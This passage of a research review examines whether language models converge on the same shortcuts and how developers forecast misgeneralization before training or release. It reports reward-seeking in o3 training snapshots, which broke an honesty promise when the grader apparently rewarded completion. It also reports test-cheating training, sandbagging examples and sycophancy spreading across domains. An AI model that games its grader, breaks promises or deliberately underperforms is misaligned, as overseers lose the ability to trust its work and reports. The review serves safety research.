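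To distinguish the strategies, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and training manuals, and fine-tuned two copies of the model on opposite versions. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Any difference in how the two copies behave shows whose wishes the model follows.

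They applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise:

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

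The late snapshot was thus much more sensitive to the grader's apparent preference. Across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the tendency to follow that preference also rose on average over the run, though not equally in every test. In a separate experiment, training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

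Højmark and colleagues also list signs of reward-seeking in another developer's models. Early training snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the model relied on that representation. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the belief experiment on published snapshots of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks therefore doesn't always produce a reward-seeker.

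The variety of the training tasks may help explain why some models become reward-seekers. *Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. A simple calculation shows the reasoning. Suppose that each task has its own good habit, which earns a reward of 1 on that task and nothing elsewhere, while reward-seeking earns 0.9 on every task. Training strengthens each strategy in proportion to the total reward it would earn. If reward-seeking starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 against the local habit, and a fixed amount of training *T* is spread evenly over *n* tasks, the final log-odds are

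log-odds = −9.2 + T × (0.9 − 1/n)

With *T* = 12, the model almost never seeks reward after training on one task. When the same amount of training is spread over five tasks, it seeks reward about 31% of the time, and with ten tasks, about 60%. Each local habit works slightly better on its own task but gets only a fraction of the training, while reward-seeking is trained on every task.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In its simplest form, it gives the change in a trait's average level as

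change = Cov(w, s)

where *s* is an answer's score for the trait and *w* is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability. Suppose that half of a model's answers contain flattery, and that a training step makes those answers 10% more likely and the rest 10% less likely. The share with flattery then rises from 50% to 55%, whether or not flattery caused the higher reward. Developers whose rewards have the same accidental correlations should therefore see the same traits spread, even if they share no data.

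Varied training might still lead different models to different motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motives that training could favour about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

### Common ancestry or independent discovery

When models from different companies share a shortcut, they may have inherited it from a common source or learned it separately. An arbitrary cue is stronger evidence of inheritance than one that models would probably learn anyway. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of using "elucidate" as a cue for code if it trained on another model's data, but only a 1% chance otherwise. Finding that cue in both models would favour inheritance by 50 to 1. If the corresponding chances for flattery were 90% and 80%, finding flattery in both would favour inheritance by only 1.1 to 1.

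By this standard, the shortcuts that recur most clearly across developers (needless refusals, flattery and overconfidence) are the least informative about their origin, because models can easily learn them independently. Developers have similar goals, and each has to teach its model to refuse some requests and contradict some users. The data for this can easily lack examples of when not to do so, and similar gaps would produce similar failures even if developers shared no text. Tülu's arbitrary cues would be better evidence of inheritance if they appeared in unrelated models, but the one cue that Murray and colleagues tested on Qwen2 had little effect.

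Only some of the routes by which models inherit shortcuts from a shared source are well documented. The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested learned from one preference collection, which many leading open reward models also use. A common web corpus could explain why models from unrelated companies choose the same wrong answers, but not habits like Tülu's closing phrase, which disappeared when the researchers changed the fine-tuning data. A shared source is least necessary to explain reward-seeking, since any model trained with automated graders has the chance to learn it.

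Shortcuts are hardest to trace when a model picks them up by training on another model's outputs. A student model can copy visible habits, such as long or flattering answers, from any teacher. Hidden preferences of the kind seen in subliminal learning generally pass only between models with the same starting weights, and even then they can change. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students whose teacher preferred vermilion gained more preference for red and scarlet than for vermilion. A search for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss a related bias in the student.

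## Predicting one model's misgeneralization from other models

Suppose that a company has tested one cow detector, found that it relies on grass, and is about to train a larger one on similar photographs. The tested detector can serve as a reference model, meaning one whose known failures are used to forecast those of another. The argument that the new detector will also miss cows on beaches has four premises and a conclusion:

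1. Models trained on similar data come to rely on the same shortcut.
2. The new model's data and training resemble the reference model's.
3. A test in which the shortcut and the core feature point to different answers has shown that the reference model relies on the shortcut.
4. Making a model larger doesn't change which cue it relies on.
5. Therefore, the new model will fail in the same way.

The argument depends on all four premises. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%. The new model might still fail for some other reason even if a premise were false.

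### Whether similar data lead to the same shortcut

The first premise has some theoretical support. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why linear classifiers trained by gradient descent use a spurious cue even on easy tasks, where one would expect them to succeed without it. They trace the problem to a geometric skew and a statistical skew that a spurious correlation creates in the data. Because both skews are properties of the data, they should affect separate training runs alike.

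Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, varying the architecture, starting weights and pretraining, and recorded which test examples each model got right. They then searched for large sets of examples on which the models that were more accurate on familiar data did worse. They used different models for the search and the final test, so the result isn't specific to the models used to choose the examples.

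One test used chest X-rays from a hospital system that was absent from the training data. Over all 71,433 images, the models' accuracy on familiar data and on the new images had a correlation of 0.86. The search found a subset of 55,000 images where the correlation was −0.60. Difficult images and wrong labels can't easily explain the negative correlation, because it was close to zero for the images that models most often misclassified. The errors of one group of models therefore helped to identify images on which another group's better models would do worse. However, the method doesn't identify the cue responsible, and all the models for a given dataset had learned the task from the same training data.

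However, models trained on the same data sometimes differ widely, as the 100 BERT models did. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a similar spread among classifiers that detect breast cancer in tissue samples. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on samples from a new hospital, so a single reference model would have been a poor guide to the others. The spread remained large after the team averaged each type of model over ten runs, so the random seed doesn't fully explain it.

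### How closely the new model's training has to match

The training data seem to matter most. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) studied how a language model's loss on one body of text relates to its loss on other texts and tasks. The pretraining data determined this relationship, while model size, training settings, the tokenizer, and even the choice between a Llama transformer and a Mamba model generally made little difference. A reference model with a different architecture could therefore still be useful for prediction if it was trained on the same data.

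Companies seldom publish their training data, and a difference in the text on one subject may be enough to make a forecast wrong. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares 6.9-billion-parameter language models pretrained on different amounts of text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effect but didn't remove it. An outsider who knew only the models' size, architecture and main sources of text would have expected them to behave alike.

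### Whether a test has exposed the shortcut

The third premise requires a test such as HANS or the cue conflict images, in which a shortcut leads to the wrong answer. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many standard robustness tests don't meet this requirement. They use data from new sources, but the spurious correlation doesn't change in a way that harms a model relying on it. According to the paper, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data should not be strongly positively correlated on a suitable test, but they are on most leading benchmarks. A reference model can therefore score well on such a benchmark and still rely on a shortcut.

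Identifying the right cue is also difficult. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), researchers working with an image dataset called Follicles chose among several corrected versions of a model by their validation scores, which depended on labels marking where the shortcut was present. With the true labels, the version with the best validation score also did best on the test set. With labels from SpRAy, an automated tool for finding shortcuts, validation scores had no meaningful relationship to test scores. SpRAy may have found a different correlation, and its groups of images seemed to differ in follicle size, but the researchers couldn't confirm this. A developer who misidentified the cue in a reference model would predict the wrong failure.

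### Whether scale changes the cue

Larger models often keep the shortcuts of smaller ones trained on the same data. For example, all three sizes of Tülu learned the same measured correlations. A larger model may also rely on a shortcut more heavily. In the X-ray study by Salaudeen and colleagues, the more accurate models did worse on most of the new images. If larger models gain accuracy in the same way, testing a small reference model would identify the larger model's shortcut but underestimate how often that model fails.

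Exceptions include some image models trained on very large datasets, which make errors unlike those of other models, and Qwen3.8-27B, which showed almost no emergent misalignment. Companies usually change the data and post-training when they build a larger model, so it's hard to attribute these exceptions to size alone. Someone relying on this premise needs to know whether the new model is only larger or was also trained differently.

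### Accuracy on the line

Predicting a model's overall accuracy is easier than predicting which cue it will use. In 2021, Miller and colleagues compared the accuracy of more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, on familiar and new data. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, after applying the probit transform to both, the models fell close to a single straight line for many pairs of datasets.

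The probit transform replaces an accuracy *p* with Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where accuracies would otherwise bunch together. The line is then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data)

The following example uses made-up numbers, with a = −0.5 and b = 0.8:

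| Accuracy on familiar data | Probit | −0.5 + 0.8 × probit | Predicted accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.17 | 57% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.53 | 70% |
| 97% | 1.88 | 1.00 | 84% |

If the first two rows describe reference models and the third describes a new one, the line predicts that the new model will score 84% on new data. A straight line through the raw percentages would predict 79%.

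R², the share of the variation in one quantity that the line accounts for, was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it, and 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data generally moved it along the line rather than off it. The effect of pretraining differed between datasets. Models pretrained on ImageNet followed the same line as other models on satellite images, but a different line on wildlife camera images.

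Miller and colleagues proved that such lines arise in a simple case where each category is a bell-shaped cluster of points. In the new data, the clusters are *s* times as far apart, the noise is *n* times as large, and the centres also move in a random direction. With many input dimensions, every linear classifier then follows nearly the same line, with a slope of *s*/*n*. If *s* = 0.7 and *n* = 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy on familiar data scores about 82% on new data. The proof requires the random movement to be unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. A test that reverses a shortcut violates this condition because it changes the cue the classifiers rely on.

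Even a close linear fit between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on a whole new test set can hide a shared shortcut. Suppose a shortcut points to the wrong answer in a quarter of the new images. One model scores 70% on the other images and 60% on these, for a total of 67.5%. A second model, more accurate on familiar data, scores 85% and 45%, for a total of 75%. The second model looks more robust overall but fails more often where the shortcut is wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues found this pattern in the X-rays.

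The relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can also reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes models trained on coloured digits, where colour was a spurious cue. Models that did better on familiar data also did better on new data when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on new data when many were wrong. On a noisy dataset, the positive relationship persisted if training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels, so two teams could see opposite trends in the same data depending on when they stopped training.

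Another method predicts accuracy on new data without labels, from how often pairs of models give the same answer. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the method works almost perfectly when the data contain no spurious correlation. When they do contain one, accuracy on new data follows a curve instead of a line, and models agree more often than their accuracy would suggest. Shared shortcuts would have this effect, because models that rely on the same cue give the same wrong answers. The method is therefore least reliable when models have converged on a shortcut.

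### Lines for unsafe advice and sycophancy

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (November 2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues reported similar lines for emergent misalignment and related changes in behaviour. They fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3, OLMo 3, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Falcon Mamba, which isn't a transformer. Some training sets contained unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and others contained sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions. A separate language model judged how often each fine-tuned model showed the same trait in the training domain and in other domains, such as cooking or DIY.

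For each pair of domains, the researchers fitted one line to all five models, using rates of bad behaviour instead of accuracies. R² was at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs in their main analysis. However, the experiment favoured high values because the points were widely spread. The researchers varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², so some models learned almost nothing while others learned the trait thoroughly.

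A harder test is to fit the line to four models and predict the fifth. The median R² was then 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits. The line did worse than the left-out model's own average (a negative R²) in 7 of 50 tests for unsafe advice and none of 40 for sycophancy. Leaving out both Qwen models, so that neither could help predict the other, lowered the medians only slightly, to 0.65 and 0.92.

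OLMo 3 was the clearest exception. After the models trained on unsafe sports advice, the slope of the line for medical questions was 0.16 for OLMo and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others. Suppose two models each give unsafe medical advice 10% of the time, and further training raises their rate of unsafe sports advice from 50% to 84%. The medical rate would rise to 13% with OLMo's slope and to 22% with a slope of 0.5. A forecast based on the other four models would therefore have overstated how far OLMo's behaviour spreads.

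The slope for unsafe advice also depended on which layers the researchers trained. When models learned from medical advice, training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63 for DIY questions, and training only the last three gave 0.37. Training the last three layers gave the lower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons. To check that this made a practical difference, the team compared models that gave unsafe answers at nearly the same rate in the training domain. Where that rate was at least 50%, models trained in the last layers gave unsafe answers less often in other domains in 94% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 percentage points. Changing weight decay or training only LoRA's added weights barely altered the slopes. Sycophancy spread almost fully to other domains whichever layers the team trained.

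A reference model is therefore only useful if its fine-tuning changed the same parts of the network. The forecaster must also use the same judge. Judging the same 547,156 answers under two different sets of instructions gave unsafe rates of 25.4% and 4.3%. The slopes were broadly similar under both, but a line fitted to one judge's rates can't be applied directly to the other's.

To make these forecasts, a developer must also first fine-tune the new model and measure its rate of bad behaviour in the training domain, because the line predicts behaviour elsewhere from that rate. Before training, the developer can use the line only for conditional forecasts, such as the likely rate of unsafe DIY advice if the model comes to give unsafe medical advice half the time.

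### Forecasting failures before training

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) introduces AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark that tests forecasts made without training the new model. Its more than 5,000 questions cover 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure more common.

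Ten of the datasets each contain examples of one failure in one subject, such as sycophantic business advice. Six contain harmless questions and answers. The other 16 come from two real post-training collections, and in most of these 16, bad examples make up 10% to 50% of the data. To find the true outcomes, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, each with one misaligned option. They counted a failure as having emerged if the model chose misaligned options significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning would normally cause in that model.

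They then divided up the variation in outcomes across the training questions:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | 0.08 |
| Dataset | 0.33 |
| Model | 0.19 |
| Interaction between model and dataset, plus noise | 0.40 |

The failure mode and dataset together account for 0.41, which is the part common to all models. If models had converged completely and measurement were perfect, this share would be 1. The true figure is probably below 0.41, because the researchers fitted the averages to the same results they were explaining. With 2,336 outcomes divided among roughly 300 combinations of dataset and failure mode, even random results would give the dataset a share of about an eighth. But some of the 0.40 in the last row is measurement noise, so models may differ less in how they respond to particular datasets than that figure suggests.

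For the forecasting test, the team held out the five most capable models and nine datasets, which gave 426 questions about new models trained on new data. The failure in question emerged in 95 of these cases. The main score was AUROC, the probability that a forecaster assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged than to a randomly chosen case where it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

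| Forecasting method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Target model forecasts its own behaviour | 0.45 |
| Leading language models, asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| Open language model fine-tuned on the forecasting task | 0.68 |
| How often the failure mode emerged in other runs | 0.71 |
| The same, plus the target model's rate before fine-tuning | 0.74 |
| Three leading language models shown weaker models' results | 0.72–0.76 |
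| Data-reading system | 0.80 |

In the test closest to the argument from a reference model, the forecasters saw how less capable models had behaved before and after fine-tuning on the same dataset. This raised the three language models' scores from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the gain came from the first reference model, and adding more than about seven didn't help.

That gain is less impressive compared with the simpler methods. Knowing only how often each failure emerged on other datasets gives 0.71, and adding the target model's rate before fine-tuning gives 0.74. Neither method requires a reference model trained on the new dataset. A single reference result may therefore help mainly by showing which failures are common in general, rather than which ones this dataset causes. The language models may also have used the results poorly, and a trained statistical model might get more out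 of them.

### Reading the training data instead

The best method needs no reference model trained on the new dataset. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the dataset's examples and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scores how consistently the data push a model towards each failure. Finally, a logistic regression, fitted to earlier fine-tuning runs, turns four numbers into a probability:

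log-odds = −1.97 + 0.96F − 0.50D + 2.40B − 0.19M

*F* is how often the failure mode emerged in the earlier runs, *D* is how strongly the data push towards this failure, *B* is their strongest push towards any failure, and *M* is the target model's rate before fine-tuning. Each is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, the forecast is 12%. A dataset one standard deviation above average on both *D* and *B* raises it to 48%. A target model one standard deviation above average on *M* changes it only from 12% to 10%. (The negative weight on *D* arises because *D* and *B* are almost perfectly correlated, and removing *D* made no real difference to the score.)

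The system reaches an AUROC of 0.801, compared with 0.736 when it can't use the content of the data. Reading the data improves how well it ranks datasets by their risk of causing a particular failure, raising the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.79, but not how well it ranks the outcomes within a single dataset, where the AUROC is 0.84 either way. Chen and colleagues conclude that the system mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is and adjusts only weakly for the model. This is indirect evidence of convergence, since a forecast that barely depends on the target model could not work if each model responded to the data in its own way.

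The system's probabilities are also fairly accurate. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, is 0.134 (lower is better). Forecasting the average rate from the earlier runs, about 25%, for every question would score about 0.174. Given the same four numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its probabilities had a Brier score of 0.206, worse than forecasting the average rate every time.

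### Using forecasts to remove harmful examples

If reading the data reveals a risk, a developer could remove the examples responsible. Chen and colleagues tested this in three ways. In the first, a language model had to find the harmful examples in a mixture of harmless answers, sycophantic business advice and "sandbagging" coding help, in which the assistant deliberately does less than it can. The model found 9% of the sandbagging examples when given neutral instructions without the forecasts, and 21% with the forecasts.

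The second test used 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a real post-training collection that had already passed OpenAI's content filter. The forecasts led to the removal of 244. The researchers fine-tuned models on the rest and compared them with models trained on all 1,000 conversations and on 756 chosen at random. The table gives the average increase in misaligned answers, in percentage points:

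| Model | All 1,000 | Filtered using forecasts | Random 756 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less |

Filtering clearly beat random removal for Qwen3.5-4B, but random removal did better for GPT-4.1, and the reversal has no tested explanation. Most effects were tiny because UltraChat contains little to remove. When sycophantic advice replaced a tenth of the conversations, filtering reduced the increase in misaligned answers by 26% for Qwen3.5-4B and 59% for Nemotron.

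The third test examined behaviour in simulated conversations rather than multiple-choice answers. An AI judge scored GPT-4.1 from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. Fine-tuning raised the score by 0.09 with the filtered data and 0.13 with the unfiltered data, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The forecasts may not carry over to open conversation because the researchers fitted the system to multiple-choice results. The system also evaluates whole datasets, whereas filtering requires a decision about each example.

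### How much convergence helps, and for which kinds of training

An AUROC of 0.80 is useful for deciding which datasets to inspect, but not for approving or rejecting them automatically. Suppose the forecaster's scores follow a bell curve for each outcome, and a developer sets the threshold to catch 80% of the failures in the 426 test questions. At an AUROC of 0.80, the forecaster would catch 76 failures and raise 120 false alarms. At 0.74, which is typical of forecasts based on weaker models' results, it would raise about 157 false alarms to catch the same 76 failures. The better forecaster avoids about a quarter of the false alarms, but most of its warnings would still be wrong.

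Researchers have shown this degree of predictability only for supervised training, in which a model learns from examples of the desired output. For image classifiers, reference models often predict overall accuracy on new data very well, but they don't reliably predict accuracy on data where a shortcut stops working. For language models, the evidence covers fine-tuning on small datasets, with 1,000 examples each in AlignmentForecastBench and a few thousand in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues. The target models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.6-27B, were also much less capable than the leading models of late 2026, so neither study shows that results from small models can predict failures in the largest ones.

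Chen and colleagues leave reinforcement learning and pretraining to future work. Forecasts may be harder for reinforcement learning because the model generates the answers it learns from, so there is no fixed set of examples to read in advance. The existing evidence is also mixed. Reward-seeking grew during training in OpenAI's o3 but did not appear in Olmo 3, so a forecast for either model based on the other would have been wrong.

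## Screening for shortcuts before training or release

A developer can look for shortcuts in the training data, in the trained model, or in a rehearsal of real use shortly before release. Testing the trained model does not require assuming that it resembles any other, but by then the developer has paid for the training. Checking the data first lets the developer change it before training. However, several of these checks rely on a measurement from another model, or from the same model before training, so they work only to the extent that the measured model resembles the trained one.

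### Ranking cues by strength

Researchers rated cues, much as Elo ratings rate chess players, to predict which of two equally predictive cues a model will follow. They chose 37 features of text, such as its language, its tone and whether it contains lies, and fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on passages in which two features always went together. In one test, every passage was either Spanish code or English prose, and the model had to sort them into two unnamed categories. When the researchers then showed it English code and Spanish prose, it sorted them by language.

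The margin of a contest is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives to the category one feature suggests over the category the other suggests, averaged over the two kinds of conflicting passage. The researchers looked for a strength *s* for each feature such that

margin of A over B ≈ s_A − s_B

For example, if language had a strength of 8 and code a strength of 3, the model would favour the category that language suggests by odds of e⁵, or about 148 to 1. When a pair of features was left out of the fitting, the fitted strengths still predicted which of the two would win 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% of the time for probes.

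The ranking also carried over to other models. On a sample of 100 pairs, the probe rankings of Qwen3-1.7B and four other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, had rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. For fine-tuned models, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.92. This is more direct evidence of convergence than shared errors are, because every contest sets two known cues against each other. But a developer can't save money by using probes to predict the ranking after fine-tuning, since the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.63 within the same model.

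Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy, and a writer's references to being an AI, all of which safety teams care about, were among the weakest features. If the lies in a training set also happen to be the unemotional passages, a lie detector trained on it will probably detect tone instead. The strengths also indicate how hard such a shortcut is to remove. When the researchers added a third kind of passage, such as English code, and labelled it by the weaker feature, the model correctly classified the unseen fourth kind in 69% of cases. Adding these passages usually failed when the strengths differed by more than about 12.7.

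When two features were almost equally strong, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model learned. This fits the idea that runs diverge when no cue is clearly strongest. But about 40% of those runs learned neither feature and gave the same answer to nearly every input, which the simple two-cue model doesn't allow for.

A single number per feature also can't always explain which of two features a model learns. The model learned mood when the training passages were either confident and happy or hedged and sad, but it learned confidence when they were either confident and sad or hedged and happy. The researchers relied heavily on AI to run the experiments. They think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, but put the chance that the overall account is right at about 80%.

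### Imitating the effect of training

A strength ranking covers only the cues that someone has thought to list. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, proposed a forecast that needs no list of cues and no reference model:

1. Run each training example through the model before fine-tuning, and record the activations at the last token in every layer.
2. Average these activations over the dataset to get a vector *h* for each layer.
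3. Ask the model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, while adding a multiple of *h* to its activations: new activations = a + αh.
4. Count how often the unwanted behaviour appears in the answers.

They tried this on datasets with hidden preferences, like the owl-loving number lists in the subliminal learning experiments. People and language models had already screened the examples, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything wrong with them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the preferred item:

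| Hidden preference | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast was in the right direction in three cases, but it greatly underestimated the change for Reagan and was for a rise for New York, where the rate collapsed. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the forecast for pandas was 23.2% and the actual rate was 63.4%.

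The method is faster than fine-tuning. The panda forecast for Qwen3-14B took 449 seconds on one graphics chip, compared with 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning. For Gemma-3-12B, it took 708 seconds instead of 7,371. But Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer who hasn't yet fine-tuned the model has no actual result to guide the choice of α, so the published forecasts probably look better than a developer's would. In one series of tests on the Reagan data, the forecast rose from 18.2% with α = 1 to 20.0% with α = 2, then fell to 11.6% with α = 3 because large values make the model produce nonsense.

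The forecasts were also wrong about which data were riskier. Wang's team predicted how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers after training on two sets of ordinary instructions and two sets of code. They forecast higher rates for the instructions (52.1% and 47.3%) than for the code (45.1% and 44.9%). After fine-tuning, the rates were higher for the code (47.9% and 45.4%) than for the instructions (44.9% and 41.9%). The differences are small, but a developer using the forecasts to decide which data to inspect first would have started with the wrong sets.

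### Auditing preference data

Preference data are easier to audit because each example contains an answer that people or models chose and one they rejected. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find features that distinguish chosen from rejected answers in Dolci, a public dataset for direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model to make chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, without a separate reward model.

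They first sorted the examples into groups with similar content. For each example and feature, they set *u* to +1 if the feature appeared only in the chosen answer, −1 if it appeared only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. They then averaged *u* over related features and calculated

Δ = average u inside the group − average u outside it

Suppose that for 30% of travel questions only the chosen answer contains a table, and for 10% only the rejected answer does, so the average is 0.20. If the average elsewhere is 0.05, then Δ is 0.15, and the data favour tables more in travel answers than in others. A cue that the data favour equally everywhere would have a Δ of zero, so a developer should check the overall averages too.

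The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data with DPO and compared its answers before and after. The predicted changes accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (an R² of 0.9). For changes specific to one kind of prompt, R² was 0.58, partly because many of these prompt types each made up only about 0.1% of the data. The audit found some examples that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests and others that rewarded flattering replies to people with speculative physics theories. After training, the model did become less likely to refuse unsafe requests.

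These forecasts don't depend on other models being alike, because the autoencoder uses the activations of the model that the developer is about to train. But the prompts for the comparison came from Dolci, so the high R² shows only that the audit can predict what a model learns under familiar conditions. It doesn't show whether the model will follow the cue or the intended property when an input has only one of them.

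### Predicting side effects on other behaviours

Data that teach one behaviour can also change others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four base models on one value at a time, such as honesty, and measured the effect on other values. They trained on 49 values and tested 66, all from the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. They used the same measure that Domingues and colleagues used for shifts in misbehaviour. A rise in a model's rate of acting on a value counts as a share of the largest possible rise, so a rise from 60% to 80% is an effect of 0.5. A fall counts as a share of the original rate.

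To forecast these effects, they represented each value as a direction in the base model's activations, for example by comparing answers that support the value with answers that oppose it. If two values have similar directions, training on one should strengthen the other. The best activation-based methods had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 for similarity between written descriptions of the values. The highest correlation possible for a method of this type was about 0.89, because it gives each pair of values a single similarity score, while training on honesty may affect kindness more than the reverse.

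The models had similar maps of which values are close to each other, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.90 between Olmo and Qwen models. Liu and colleagues used one Olmo model to sort values into four groups, and these groups matched the side effects of training in Qwen models better than two existing classifications did. A developer could therefore learn something about a new model from an older one's map. But a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, so the map is more useful for choosing which side effects to test than for ruling any out.

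### Proposing a cue and testing whether the model uses it

Once a model is trained, a developer can test directly whether it relies on shortcuts. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a tool that does this for text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes possible cues, each written as a short program that returns true or false, such as one that checks whether the second sentence contains a negation. The tool keeps the cues that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data, then checks whether the classifier chooses that label too often on examples where the cue is present but that label is wrong.

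For the rules that pass, one language model edits examples to remove the cue while preserving the right answer. The program confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the suspected label reliably drops by more than three percentage points, the tool counts the cue as a shortcut the classifier uses. Human auditors found that 94 of 100 accepted edits preserved the right answer.

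On MNLI, the sentence-pair task that McCoy and colleagues used, the tool tested ten cues. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six of those nine, with the same results for all three seeds. A developer using BERT as a reference model for RoBERTa would have found all six of RoBERTa's shortcuts, along with three false alarms. Using RoBERTa as the reference for BERT would have missed three shortcuts. Neither model relied on the tenth cue, although it strongly predicted the label in the data.

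Unlike HANS, the tool isn't limited to a fixed list of cues, but it can't find cues that are hard to write as a rule, such as topic or a subtle style. Its edits also remove several cues at once when they occur together, so the effect it measures may be larger than any one cue's effect. SURF, the search tool used on commercial models, can find misplaced behaviour of almost any kind but doesn't isolate the cue that caused it.

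### Replaying real conversations

A shortcut matters more if users often trigger it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed real ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often OpenAI's models would misbehave. They removed users' identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. GPT-5 checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team ran the same checks on real conversations.

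OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, for kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time. The simulation's typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

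The simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as the previous model. That assumption is the simplest form of the argument from a reference model, and it worked well because nine of the 20 rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5. Of the 11 rates that changed more, the simulation was closer on eight. Successive models from one developer are far from independent, so this result provides little evidence about convergence between companies. It does suggest that a developer should start from the old model's rates and use simulation to look for changes.

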